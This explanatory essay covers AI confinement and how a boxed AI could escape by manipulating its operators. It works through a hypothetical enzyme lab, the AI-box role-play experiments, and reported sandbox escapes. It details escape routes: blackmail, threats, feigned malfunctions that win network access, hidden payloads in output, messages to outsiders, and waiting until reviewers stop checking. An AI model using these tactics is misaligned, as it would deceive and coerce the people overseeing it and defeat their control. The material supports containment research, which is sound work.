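# How a confined AI could get out by manipulating the people who run it

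## What does it mean to confine an AI, and why are people part of the box?

Confining an AI means running it so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. The restricted system is "the box", and an operator is anyone whose work brings them into contact with the AI or its output. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks radio emissions, and "containment" more broadly, to include measures involving the rest of the world.

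The usual reason to confine an AI is to test it. Developers cannot know in advance how a new system will behave, and *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, predicts that prudent teams will do significant testing before using a very capable AI. A system that might tamper with its own tests, or copy itself to other computers, needs barriers during testing. Babcock and colleagues describe containment as a tool for developing AIs with sturdier safety properties, rather than as a long-term solution. One such property is corrigibility, which means that an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them.

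In practice a box has layers. The innermost is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running or testing a model or program. A firewall may block most network traffic, or the developers may leave an air gap, meaning that the computer has no network connection to the outside world. Questions and test data still go in, answers and logs come out, and technicians look after the hardware.

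If a confined AI can't send anything out, its owners can't learn anything from it, including whether it is safe. So every useful box has at least one opening, and sooner or later a person reads what comes through it.

How narrow to make that opening depends largely on how much of a burden researchers will accept. Babcock and colleagues call ordinary tools such as sandboxes and firewalls "light" containment, because researchers can use them without much trouble. "Medium" containment adds a modest burden, for example by stopping the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs. "Heavy" containment has to hold even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. One version lets out only the answers to a few yes/no questions, in shuffled order, so the AI can't compose an argument. Babcock and colleagues doubt that developers in a competitive race would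 accept such limits, since anyone who did would fall behind.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before there were capable AIs to confine. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, needs the customer's income figures. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files, but it might still pass those figures to its owner, probably without the customer ever noticing. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the customer who runs it.

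Lampson listed ways the data could leak. The program could write the data to a file that its owner collects later. It could encode the data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. A strict format would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. The program could also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine could detect the pattern from changes in the machine's performance.

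Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson thought this "total isolation" quite impractical, since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information and would have to be banned. He proposed instead that the customer trust the operating system, which would force the program's bill, timing and so on to match what the customer has specified. This works well enough for a bill, because the customer can calculate the right amount from published prices and reject anything else.

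Lampson's analysis fits AI imperfectly in two ways. First, his program already has an accomplice, an owner who is waiting outside and knows the code, so ten bits are enough to pass along part of a password. A confined AI may have nobody outside and would first have to win someone over, which presumably takes many more bits. This is the argument for the yes/no box. Second, Lampson's rules leave the channel to the caller open, because the caller is the only one entitled to the output. A confined AI's caller is its operator, the person it might manipulate. An AI could obey all of Lampson's rules and still persuade its operator to switch off the firewall.

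Lampson called the bill a "legitimate channel" and the pattern of machine load a "covert channel", meaning one that nobody intended to carry information at all. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy applies the distinction to AI: a text terminal is a legitimate channel, and a processor fan that the AI speeds up and slows down to send Morse code is a covert one.

Discussions of boxed AI often use a related term, "side channel", which in computer security means an unintended path by which a system leaks information. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *covert channel* as one that two cooperating parties use to pass information in breach of the system's security policy. In a *Side-Channel Attack*, as NIST defines it, the attacker needs no cooperation from the system and exploits what an encryption device leaks through its timing, power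 consumption, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions.

Calling the people around a confined AI a side channel extends the term, because an operator at a terminal is on the main channel, which the designers meant to open. The designers did not intend the words on the screen to change what the operator does about the firewall. The looser usage is still useful because it puts the staff on the same list of channels to check as the cables and the cooling fan.

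### Who is in contact with a confined AI

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, states that human oversight introduces its own vulnerabilities, and that an AI could discover weaknesses such as limited memory and variable emotions by dealing with people. Which weaknesses matter depends on who the people are and what they control. In a typical laboratory, they might include the following:

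| Who | Contact with the AI | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Write its tasks, read its answers and logs | The tools it has during a test, the design of the next test, the finding that it is safe |
| System administrators | See alerts, error messages and resource use; may never converse with it | Accounts, firewall rules, storage, physical connections |
| Managers | Read summaries and results, some of which the AI may have drafted | Budgets, deadlines, the decision to end a test or put the AI to use |
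| Users | Ask it questions and work with the answers | What happens to the output: whether to run its code or pass on its files |
| Outside reviewers | Examine it for a limited time | The verdict that managers or regulators rely on |

A gatekeeper is an operator whose approval can give the AI more access, or an outsider with similar power, such as an engineer at the data centre that houses the machine. Most of the people in the table have this kind of power, though several probably wouldn't think of themselves as gatekeepers.

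Babcock and colleagues are somewhat reassured that only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, because a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But they add that messages might reach people outside that group, and that the act of freeing an AI can look harmless, especially to a non-expert who does not realize why plugging something in matters.

A release happens when a person gives the AI access that the box is meant to deny, whether or not the person realises it. A technical escape happens when the AI gets past its restrictions through a flaw in software, hardware or configuration, without persuading or tricking anyone. For example, if an administrator mistypes a firewall rule and leaves a port open, and the AI finds it, that is a technical escape. If the administrator opens the same port because the AI reported a fault that does not exist, that is a release.

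Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. Security professionals call it social engineering when someone deceives or pressures people into granting access. An AI could in principle get out without manipulating anyone, by giving honest reasons to a person who is able to open the box but not authorized to.

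### Four things that "getting out" can mean

The phrase covers outcomes that differ a great deal in how easily anyone could undo them.

The mildest form of escape is gaining more permissions. The AI stays on the same machine, but someone lets it run code, write to a shared folder or keep notes between sessions. An administrator can revoke a permission in seconds, provided somebody notices the mistake before the AI uses that permission to get another.

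A network connection gives the model more reach. Its operators can still disconnect it, because it runs on their hardware, but they cannot take back what it has already sent.

Escape can also mean that a copy of the model ends up elsewhere, which is probably what most people picture. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. Once a copy is running on a computer the operators do not control, shutting down the original does little to contain the AI. Babcock and colleagues worry about copies on internet-connected computers and about dormant copies hidden in the built-in software of devices.

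Finally, an AI can influence events without leaving the box or getting anyone to change a setting. An engineer installs code the AI wrote, or a manager follows its advice about which project to fund, and the effects spread well beyond the box. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examines "oracles", confined AIs that can only answer questions, and warns that people could still fall for traps or social engineering, or become dependent on the oracle. The paper nonetheless rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs. This kind of influence is not a release, because the AI gains no access, and it can work through anyone who acts on the output, not just a gatekeeper. It may also be the hardest outcome to detect, since the access logs look normal and the operators already wanted to act on the AI's answers.

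### Two early arguments that the box cannot hold

Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and then use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

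At that ratio, a master who takes one minute to read and answer a message gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next one. The advice also has to be good, or at least look good, because the masters follow it for their own benefit and free the prisoner as a side effect.

The thought experiment is persuasive that speed gives a prisoner more time to plan, but less persuasive about everything else. The prisoner hears from the masters perhaps once every two years, and so can test very few guesses about how they will react. Vinge doubted that speed alone adds much insight, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human understanding from a thousand years of living as a dog. His prisoner is human and starts with a good understanding of what people want and believe, which a confined AI would have to acquire some other way.

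In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers presented the "leakproof singularity", a plan for developing very intelligent AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, developers would allow no "red pills" (ways out of the simulation, named after the film *The Matrix*), provide no external input, and go slowly. People would watch the simulation, but the minds inside must not be able to tell how the watchers reacted.

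In his 2010 paper, Chalmers argued that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI must have some effect on us to be of any use or interest. At a minimum we have to observe it, and once we do, information has leaked out. The people who built the simulation will presumably also have some way to give the AI more access, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on using it. An AI somewhat more intelligent than humans could tell them about the diseases it would cure if they let it. One vastly more intelligent could work out from human psychology which messages would persuade them to release it. Banning conversation would not be enough, because an AI that had read human texts could model the people watching and behave, inside its simulated world, in whatever way would lead them to let it out. Chalmers concluded that information must not leak in either, but conceded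 that even the design of the simulated world would contain clues about its designers.

It is hard to dispute that observing an AI lets information out, but this does not show that the AI could escape. Even a yes/no answer leaks information, and nobody has lost control of a system just by reading one. The argument depends on the stronger claim that some message would get a given gatekeeper to release the AI, and that the AI could find this message and fit it through the channel. Chalmers thought this would be straightforward for a vastly superhuman AI. He cited the AI-box experiments, role-played conversations in which one person, as the AI, tries to talk another, as gatekeeper, into releasing it. He was more hopeful about early systems, and thought that avoiding communication might allow at least an initial period of safe observation.

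That hope is less realistic now because it relied on keeping information about people away from the AI, and today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing before anyone begins to test them. Yampolskiy (2011) responded to Chalmers in *Leakproofing the singularity* with a more secure confinement protocol, but claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm.

### Where the question applies in 2026

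Most AI models that people use in 2026 are not in a box in this sense. Many search the web, run code and send messages, so they already have much of the access that a gatekeeper would be guarding. The question of whether to release an AI applies most directly to test environments, where developers examine models before deciding what to allow them to do, and to future systems that someone may judge too dangerous to connect.

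Developers are reconsidering how isolated AI models should be, even during testing. Technology companies kept their sandboxes strictly isolated for decades, according to CFi.CN's *AI模型多次逃出沙箱入侵真实系统 测试安全面临重大变革* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Some specialists now argue that full isolation makes a model's real abilities hard to measure, and Irregular, a testing company, suggests giving certain models controlled access to real networks. The debate follows several sandbox escapes, including one described in ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), in which OpenAI models reached the open internet. If controlled access becomes the norm, someone will have to decide how much each model gets, based partly on the model's own output.

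## By what routes could a confined AI get people to release it?

An operator may release a confined AI without knowing it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes several ways an oracle might get out, including feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, and answers whose effects on the world eventually lead to its release. Unlike an operator who takes a bribe, one who acts on a misleading answer probably doesn't know what the AI gains from it. A rule against releasing the AI gives little protection in that case, because the operator doesn't see that the rule applies to the task at hand.

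These routes draw on an ability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called social manipulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists it among six "superpowers", abilities in which an AI far exceeds the agents around it. An AI could use it to escape human control and win supporters. An AI that lacked the ability at first could perhaps develop it if it were very good at AI research. A boxed AI would need permission to retrain itself or change its own code, which its operators can refuse. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy (2016) lists manipulation, which he calls social engineering, first among possible escape paths, before attacks on the computer's resources and attacks that use unknown physics.

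Bostrom also advised people who question an untrustworthy oracle to limit how many questions they ask and how much detail they read, because it "might not take many bits of communication" for an AI with this superpower to get them to do what it wants. *Book review* (2026), a blogger's reassessment of *Superintelligence*, calls the passage an excellent prediction. The argument is nearly circular, since an AI with the superpower can manipulate people more or less by definition. A laboratory would need to know how much skill it takes to manipulate a particular person through a particular channel, which depends on the route.

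An imaginary laboratory illustrates the routes. Five people are looking for an enzyme that breaks down plastic waste, and an AI running on a server with no network connection designs their procedures. A biochemist types in the latest results and asks what to try next, the AI writes a procedure, a second biochemist reviews it, and a technician carries it out. An administrator looks after the server. The head of the laboratory controls the budget and will soon decide whether to let the AI run the instruments directly, which would mean connecting it to the building's network.

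### Winning over a gatekeeper

To persuade someone to release it knowingly, the AI has to identify a person who is able to, work out what that person wants or fears, and make a case to them. The person then has to stay convinced until they act. People sleep on decisions and mention them to colleagues, and the AI takes no part in those conversations.

The AI can learn much of what it needs to manipulate people from the material it is given to work on. Babcock and colleagues warn that developing advanced AI creates new kinds of sensitive information, including facts that an AI could use for social engineering. In the laboratory, the timestamps on a data file could show who works late and alone, and a remark about a grant deadline could show who is worried.

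The simplest approach is to argue that access would do good. Chalmers imagined an AI that describes the diseases it would cure. The laboratory's AI could say that with direct control of the instruments, it would test hundreds of enzymes overnight instead of four a day. That may well be true, which makes this approach hard to guard against. The AI needs only a correct estimate and a laboratory head who wants results, not any special insight into that person. The approach fails if someone finds a way to get the benefit without giving the AI access. The second biochemist could suggest hiring another technician, or having a person load each night's batch by hand.

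An AI that appeals to sympathy tries to get the gatekeeper to release it for its own sake. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, reports the theologian Robert Geraci's view that robots would have to convince most people they are conscious before society accepted them as equals. A confined AI might have to convince only one person, most likely the biochemist who deals with it all day. But a biochemist who comes to believe that the AI suffers could do something short of releasing it, such as asking the head to change how the team treats it. The head has hardly used the system and would hear the case second-hand, so might be harder to persuade.

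Bargaining is difficult because whichever side delivers first has to trust the other. The gatekeeper could accept the AI's help and then refuse to release it, or release the AI and get nothing in return. Small, repeated exchanges get around this problem because each side risks little at a time. For example, the AI might help the technician with a private project during quiet hours and get slightly longer sessions in return. The extra time doesn't release the AI, but the technician now has something to hide from the head. Telling a colleague early would end the arrangement, but doing so gets harder the longer the technician waits.

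A confined AI could threaten to reveal a person's secret unless they release it. Exposure is probably the most likely threat, because several people read what the AI writes, so it could carry out the threat from inside the box. It would first have to find something damaging, such as a result that someone has quietly altered. The person could still confess to whoever is in charge, and everyone would then learn that the AI is willing to make threats. A failed threat would therefore hurt the AI much more than a failed argument.

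In a 2010 forum post by Stuart Armstrong, first author of *Thinking inside the box*, an AI threatens to create millions of conscious copies of its gatekeeper, put each one in the gatekeeper's exact situation, and torture every copy that refuses to release it. The gatekeeper then has to wonder whether they are the original or one of the copies. If a million copies have the same experiences as the original, the chance of being the original seems to be one in a million and one.

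Doubting the AI doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the AI is telling the truth about having made a million copies of them. By one method of reasoning, the gatekeeper's chance of being a copy is then also about one in a thousand. A rival method gives more weight to possibilities that contain more observers. It puts the chance at about 99.9 percent, because the expected number of copies is a thousand, against one original. Philosophers have not settled which method is right.

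The threat also faces practical objections. Copying a person's mind would presumably take far more computing power than a laboratory server has, and detailed knowledge of their brain that typed conversation doesn't provide. A gatekeeper who can release the AI can usually also switch off the machine. And the threat only helps the AI if the gatekeeper is likely to give in, so a known policy of refusing removes most of the reason to make it.

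The AI may not need to win over the person with the final say. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a forum post, points out that manipulated researchers can help the AI break other safeguards, and that adding an information channel is one of the strongest ways to weaken those safeguards. In the laboratory, the first biochemist could become the AI's advocate at the meeting about the instruments. The head would hear the case from a trusted colleague and might never learn which arguments came from the AI unless somebody asked.

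### Getting access without anyone noticing

In a feigned malfunction, the AI shows signs of a fault that operators usually repair by giving it more access. An operator who believes the fault is real makes the repair, and the AI uses the access before anyone revokes it. The AI has to know what the operators can see and which repair they will try first, but it doesn't have to converse with anyone. *The AGI Containment Problem* counts logs and debugging output among the channels through which an AI could reach its operators, including the administrator. In the same paper, Babcock and colleagues suggest that alarm systems might need to censor the details of what set them off, presumably because an AI that triggers an alarm on purpose can choose part of what the alarm reports.

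Suppose the laboratory's AI starts returning half-finished procedures and errors that suggest its library of enzyme data is corrupt. The administrator could copy a fresh library onto a disk, or could connect the server to the internet for an hour and download one, which is quicker. The AI wants the administrator to choose the download. Its plan fails if the administrator uses the disk, restores the whole system from a backup, or asks a colleague to take a look first. It can also fail if the biochemist notices that the trouble began a week after the head refused the AI a network connection. Each fake fault that ends in a restart makes the next one look more suspicious.

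Useful output can have the same effect. Like the advice from Vinge's prisoner, a piece of work can do what the operators asked and something else too. They check the part they asked for, then use all of it. The laboratory's AI might write a control file for an instrument on the building's network. If the file runs the experiment correctly but also lets the AI send data to other machines, the technician who loads it has released the AI. This is close to a technical escape, but it still requires a person to trust the file enough to load it.

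This route takes foresight more than charm, because the AI must predict how machines and people it has never observed will react, and it may not get a second try. It could plausibly hide an effect in one file. A longer plan, in which a procedure leads to a paper, the paper to a grant and the grant to a new server with a network connection, would depend on dozens of guesses about other people's decisions. The second biochemist can stop the single-file plan by reading the file line by line, or by writing a new one from the AI's description of the experiment.

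As a partial remedy, Yampolskiy proposed in *Leakproofing the singularity* that operators ask only "safe questions", which people could in principle answer without the AI's help. Asking which of two well-known methods to try first would qualify. Nobody would then have to load a file they don't understand. But over hundreds of such choices, the AI would still strongly influence which results the team sees.

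### Recruiting someone outside the team

Unlike Lampson's program, a confined AI would have to find its own accomplice. It would need to get a message out of the laboratory to someone who understands it, wants to help, and is able to.

Getting a message out may be the easiest part of escaping. Babcock and colleagues want designers to analyse the channels through which an AI might leave messages for untrained personnel, including messages hidden inside ordinary output. The laboratory in the example sends procedures to a contract manufacturer and publishes data files with its papers, and a service engineer visits twice a year. Nobody has warned the people these channels reach about the AI.

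A willing helper is harder to find. A stranger who finds an odd request in a data file will probably ignore it or report it to the laboratory. The AI can't search for sympathetic people, and it may wait months for a reply or be unable to receive one. The AI might do better with someone who already has a use for it. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala lists criminal and terrorist purposes among the reasons people might set an AI free.

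A government could be another ally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that an AI could already have begged refuge in a rogue state's data centre by the time its operators notice an escape attempt. That state could run a copy on hardware that nobody else can switch off. But the AI would need a way to reach the government and send it the copy, so this looks more like the second stage of an escape than the first.

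Outsiders seldom control the box, either. The service engineer might plug a laptop into the wrong machine, but most outsiders would have to work through someone on the team, perhaps by bribing the administrator, who can refuse. The biochemist who sends out the procedures has an earlier chance to stop this route by rewriting them in her own words, which will destroy most hidden messages. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to an AI's output for the same purpose.

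### Waiting for the checks to lapse

An AI may also get more access without asking for it. If it does good work for months and the staff's checks turn up nothing, the staff may shorten the checks or stop them. After that, the AI can do something that a check would have caught, or the staff may offer it more access.

Bostrom called the deliberate version a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a smarter-than-human AI to have a strong incentive to wait and conceal its plans. They add that companies have tended to explain away the warnings they did get by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived.

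Suppose the second biochemist has reviewed 200 of the AI's procedures and found none dangerous. By a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of clean results), she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of its procedures are dangerous. She might reasonably decide to skim the next one, but the rule assumes that it comes from the same process as the last 200. If the AI behaves well because she checks, that assumption fails when she stops checking, and she could not have learned this from any number of clean reviews.

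The AI has to stick to such a plan for months. If operators wipe its memory after every session, it has to arrive at the same plan independently each time. It must also tell a real lapse in security from a test. Waiting is also risky because the operators may replace the AI with a newer model before it acts. Sotala argues that an AI with rivals may act early, even with a slim chance of success, if it expects its chances to get worse.

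Checks can lapse without the AI planning it. Babcock and colleagues worry that researchers will break something critical to security when containment gets in the way of their work. The head of the laboratory could watch for this by counting how many procedures the reviewer sends back, or by occasionally including a faulty one to see whether she catches it.

### People who release it for their own reasons

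In all the plans so far, the AI has to get past people who want to keep it confined. Sotala points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that some people may want to release it.

One reason people might release a confined AI is profit. A company that lets an AI act on its own can move faster than one that makes it wait for approval, which puts pressure on competitors to do the same. Automated trading has grown despite dangers like the software glitch that lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Sotala takes this growth as a sign that some firms will accept such risks if the potential profit is large enough. Established companies have more to lose, which gives start-ups a chance to compete by taking more risk.

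Other people might release the AI on principle, because they think confinement wrongs it, or because they have come to see it as something like their child. Yampolskiy describes a more extreme view, held by some scientists, that machines are the next step in evolution and humanity has no right to stand in their way.

Researchers might also release an AI because they wrongly believe that it is too weak to do harm or that they have given it good values. Desperate people might release an AI they know is dangerous, hoping it will save them. Sotala takes this case from the economist James Miller, whose examples include a person close to death and the losing side in a war. Someone who mainly values their own survival would prefer even a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.

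In the laboratory, this route depends on the head. If a rival group is about to announce a similar enzyme and the money runs out in June, the head may connect the AI to the instruments knowing the risk. The other four can object but can't overrule the head, so an effective check would have to come from outside, perhaps from a funder or a university safety committee. Even that would protect only one laboratory, and Sotala observes that one group's successful confinement may achieve little if another group later builds an AI and sets it free.

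Manipulation can still play a part in such decisions. An AI that drafts the head's summary of the competition could make the rival group look closer to success than it is, and it would be hard to tell afterwards how much the summary affected the decision.

Sotala calls his scenarios "disjunctive", meaning any one of them would be enough, so blocking a single route does not make an AI safe. If five routes each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 23 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent. A team careful enough to stop one route will probably stop several, while a careless team may leave all five open. A failed attempt at blackmail would also put everyone on guard.

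### Advice that everyone follows

In Sotala's remaining case, the AI gains control without leaving the box. People may lack the time, confidence or motivation to check its advice, especially once it has a reputation for being right. They come to follow the advice routinely and find it difficult to challenge. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn raised this concern in 1992 about APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors. They thought it might in effect begin to dictate clinical decisions.

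People may also follow an AI's advice to avoid blame. Sotala cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's remark that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the outcome, and he suggests that following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better. In his corporate example, the AI officially only gives advice, but it has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Sometimes people also have too little time to disagree. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that the operators of some missile defence systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

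This route requires very little social skill from the AI. It needs a good record and people who keep asking it questions. But it can influence only the decisions that people bring to it, and one spectacular mistake could lead them to stop consulting it.

Everyone in the laboratory can still veto a procedure. The technician can refuse to carry it out, and the head can refuse to pay for it. But they would need a reason to refuse, and if nobody on the team designs procedures any more, the AI's explanation of a procedure may be the only one they have. The team could avoid this by having one biochemist keep designing some experiments without the AI, so that they can compare its advice with something. That work takes time, and a head who is short of money might well cut it first.

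### Would a confined AI try to get out?

Many of these routes assume the AI is trying to gain access, but it isn't obvious why it would. People resent captivity because they are animals with needs that captivity frustrates. Developers don't have to build that resentment into a machine that designs enzymes.

The usual reply is that the AI doesn't need to resent anything to seek release, because access helps with almost any goal. Babcock and colleagues rely on the "basic AI drives" thesis, associated with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which predicts that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as protecting itself, improving itself and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to find a better enzyme would probably find one sooner with more computers and direct control of the instruments, and would not find one at all if somebody switched it off. Deception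 doesn't require a human-like motive either. MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, calls an AI "deceptive" if its planning algorithm identifies some human misconception as useful for its goals.

This reply establishes that access would be useful, but an attempt to get it also carries a risk. Suppose an AI scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Its task is to find one good enzyme, and it expects to score 0.90 if it stays inside, 0.95 with more access, and 0.20 if the operators catch it trying and shut it down. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 93 percent:

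(0.90 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 0.93

An AI with an open-ended goal, such as learning as much as possible about enzymes, might expect a value of 0.10 if it stays inside, 0.90 if it gains access and 0 if it is caught. An attempt is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 11 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a modest task that the AI can finish in the box gives it little reason to take risks, and why a goal without an end point is more worrying.

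The calculation also assumes an AI that plans ahead, knows it is in a box and weighs outcomes consistently. An AI that cares only about its current procedure gains little from later access, and *The AGI Containment Problem* accepts that not all systems would develop the predicted subgoals. Sotala thinks that, with cautious design, developers might be able to give an AI some internal motivation to stay contained, backed up by external safeguards.

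Relying on that motivation brings back the original problem. Bostrom distinguished between limiting what an AI can do and giving it goals that suit people, according to a summary of his book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Boxing limits what an AI can do. Anyone who says a confined AI won't try to leave is assuming that it already has goals that suit people, and developers confine an AI largely because they don't yet know whether it does.

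Babcock and colleagues argue that the drives thesis is useful even if it is false, because it gives a kind of upper bound on how difficult containment could be. That is a good reason to design a box with the thesis in mind, but it doesn't show how likely an escape attempt is. Observations of real systems are better evidence of that. Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies have seen AIs planning to steal their own weights "with some regularity".

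The objection also counts against some routes more than others. An AI has no reason to blackmail a technician or recruit a stranger unless doing so serves one of its goals. But a tired reviewer will skim the two-hundredth procedure, and a company short of money will connect its AI to the network, whether or not getting out would serve the AI's goals.

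## What did the AI-box experiments show?

Chalmers cited the AI-box experiments when he argued that a vastly superhuman AI could talk its way out of confinement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), began these role-played conversations in 2002. People had repeatedly proposed to him that an AI be kept in sealed hardware until its makers were sure it was safe. When he replied that an AI more intelligent than a human could persuade them to let it out, they answered that nothing it said could change their minds. Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that the experiment was meant to show that such people are wrong.

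### The 2002 protocol

Yudkowsky played the first two games with only two rules, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He then wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to try it. Under the rules that Yudkowsky set out:

- The players communicate only by text, in a private chat, for a minimum time they agree beforehand. He recommends at least two hours.
- The person playing the AI can't offer or threaten anything in the real world. The only money at stake is a "handicap", which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out.
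- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player can lie, and is free of the ethical limits that usually apply to persuasion.
- The AI player decides how tests turn out within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that here is one. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the story skips ahead a week.
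- The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and can't consult anyone real.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

He also suggests announcing each game and its handicap in public beforehand, which makes it harder to bury a bad result.

Some of these rules help the AI player. A real gatekeeper could take a week to cool off and talk to colleagues. Other rules help the gatekeeper, especially the rule that the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly releases the AI. The AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper gives the AI a limited internet connection or accepts the blueprint for a machine that could free it. The game also leaves out people like the night janitor with a mobile phone, whom Yudkowsky says a real AI might persuade if security were lax. So the experiments test one route out of the box, an open appeal to a person who knows what they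 are being asked to do.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with a handicap of $10, and against David McFadzean in July, with a handicap of $20. Both released him. Yudkowsky announced both results to the mailing list on 6 July in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002).

*Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three more games. By then people were offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. A typical offer was $5,000 if he could get the person to release him, so a gatekeeper who gave in would now have to pay, unlike in the earlier games. He checked that the players could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped there because he "didn't like the person [he] turned into when [he] started to lose".

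The participants have said little about what happened. When McFadzean agreed to play, he knew that Russell had let the AI out, but was still convinced that nothing could make him do the same. Russell Wallace, one of the two who refused, took the question of release seriously but wrote that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it", according to *AI-box experiment*, a critical wiki article. Yudkowsky has said of his method only that he used no clever trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way".

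Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, but five games are too few to establish that gatekeepers are more likely to hold out when more money is at stake. If the stakes made no difference, and three of the five games were going to end in release anyway, both low-stakes games would be among those three 30 percent of the time. The gatekeepers also differed in their attitudes. Yudkowsky thought that the first two sincerely believed no AI could persuade them, whereas the later ones were curious.

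### Later games

Other people took up the game on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. In 2013, a user called Tuxedage reported one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and two defeats as the AI in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. The fullest account of a release is pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), datawitch described giving in as the gatekeeper. Two players who failed as the AI described their games in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and in Double's *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*.

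| AI player | Games | Releases | Money | Main differences from the 2002 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 | $10 and $20 handicaps, then offers of thousands for a release | Few agreed rules in the first two |
| Tuxedage | 4 | 1 | In the win, $20 to play and $40 for the release; in the last two defeats, $300 and $750 | In the last three, the gatekeeper had to engage with the arguments and do nothing else |
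| Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage | 1 | 0 | Not reported | None reported |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 1 | None reported | Tuxedage's rules, with a backstory agreed beforehand |
| Ra, against datawitch | 1 | 1 | None | No public announcement beforehand |
| Anonymous, in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* | 1 | 0 | Not reported | None reported |
| Double | 1 | 0 | None | A witness was present |

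That makes six releases in 14 games. Tuxedage gives his own record as three wins and three losses, which adds up only if it includes games he played as gatekeeper, because he won one of his four games as the AI.

Tuxedage's main rule change was to require the gatekeeper to pay attention. The 2002 protocol let gatekeepers type "k" after every message or browse the web for two hours. Tuxedage banned the first as contrary to the spirit of the experiment and the second because it breaks immersion. These bans probably help the AI player, but it is hard to say how much, since Tuxedage won only one of his three games under the new rules. The gatekeeper in that game, SoundLogic, was at first unsure about having released him. After more thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision and described having been in a "let the AI out of the box phase". A temporary change of mind like this would be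 enough for a real AI to get out if one person could release it alone.

Alexei, the next gatekeeper, worried that the AI player could invent facts that would force him to let the AI out, so he and Tuxedage agreed that the gatekeeper would control the facts of the story. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died every day it stayed inside, Alexei could reply that nobody dies in this world. He held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, but he came close to giving in a couple of times and believed he would have lost under the usual rules. Before the game, Alexei had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2 percent, and Tuxedage had put it at 90 percent.

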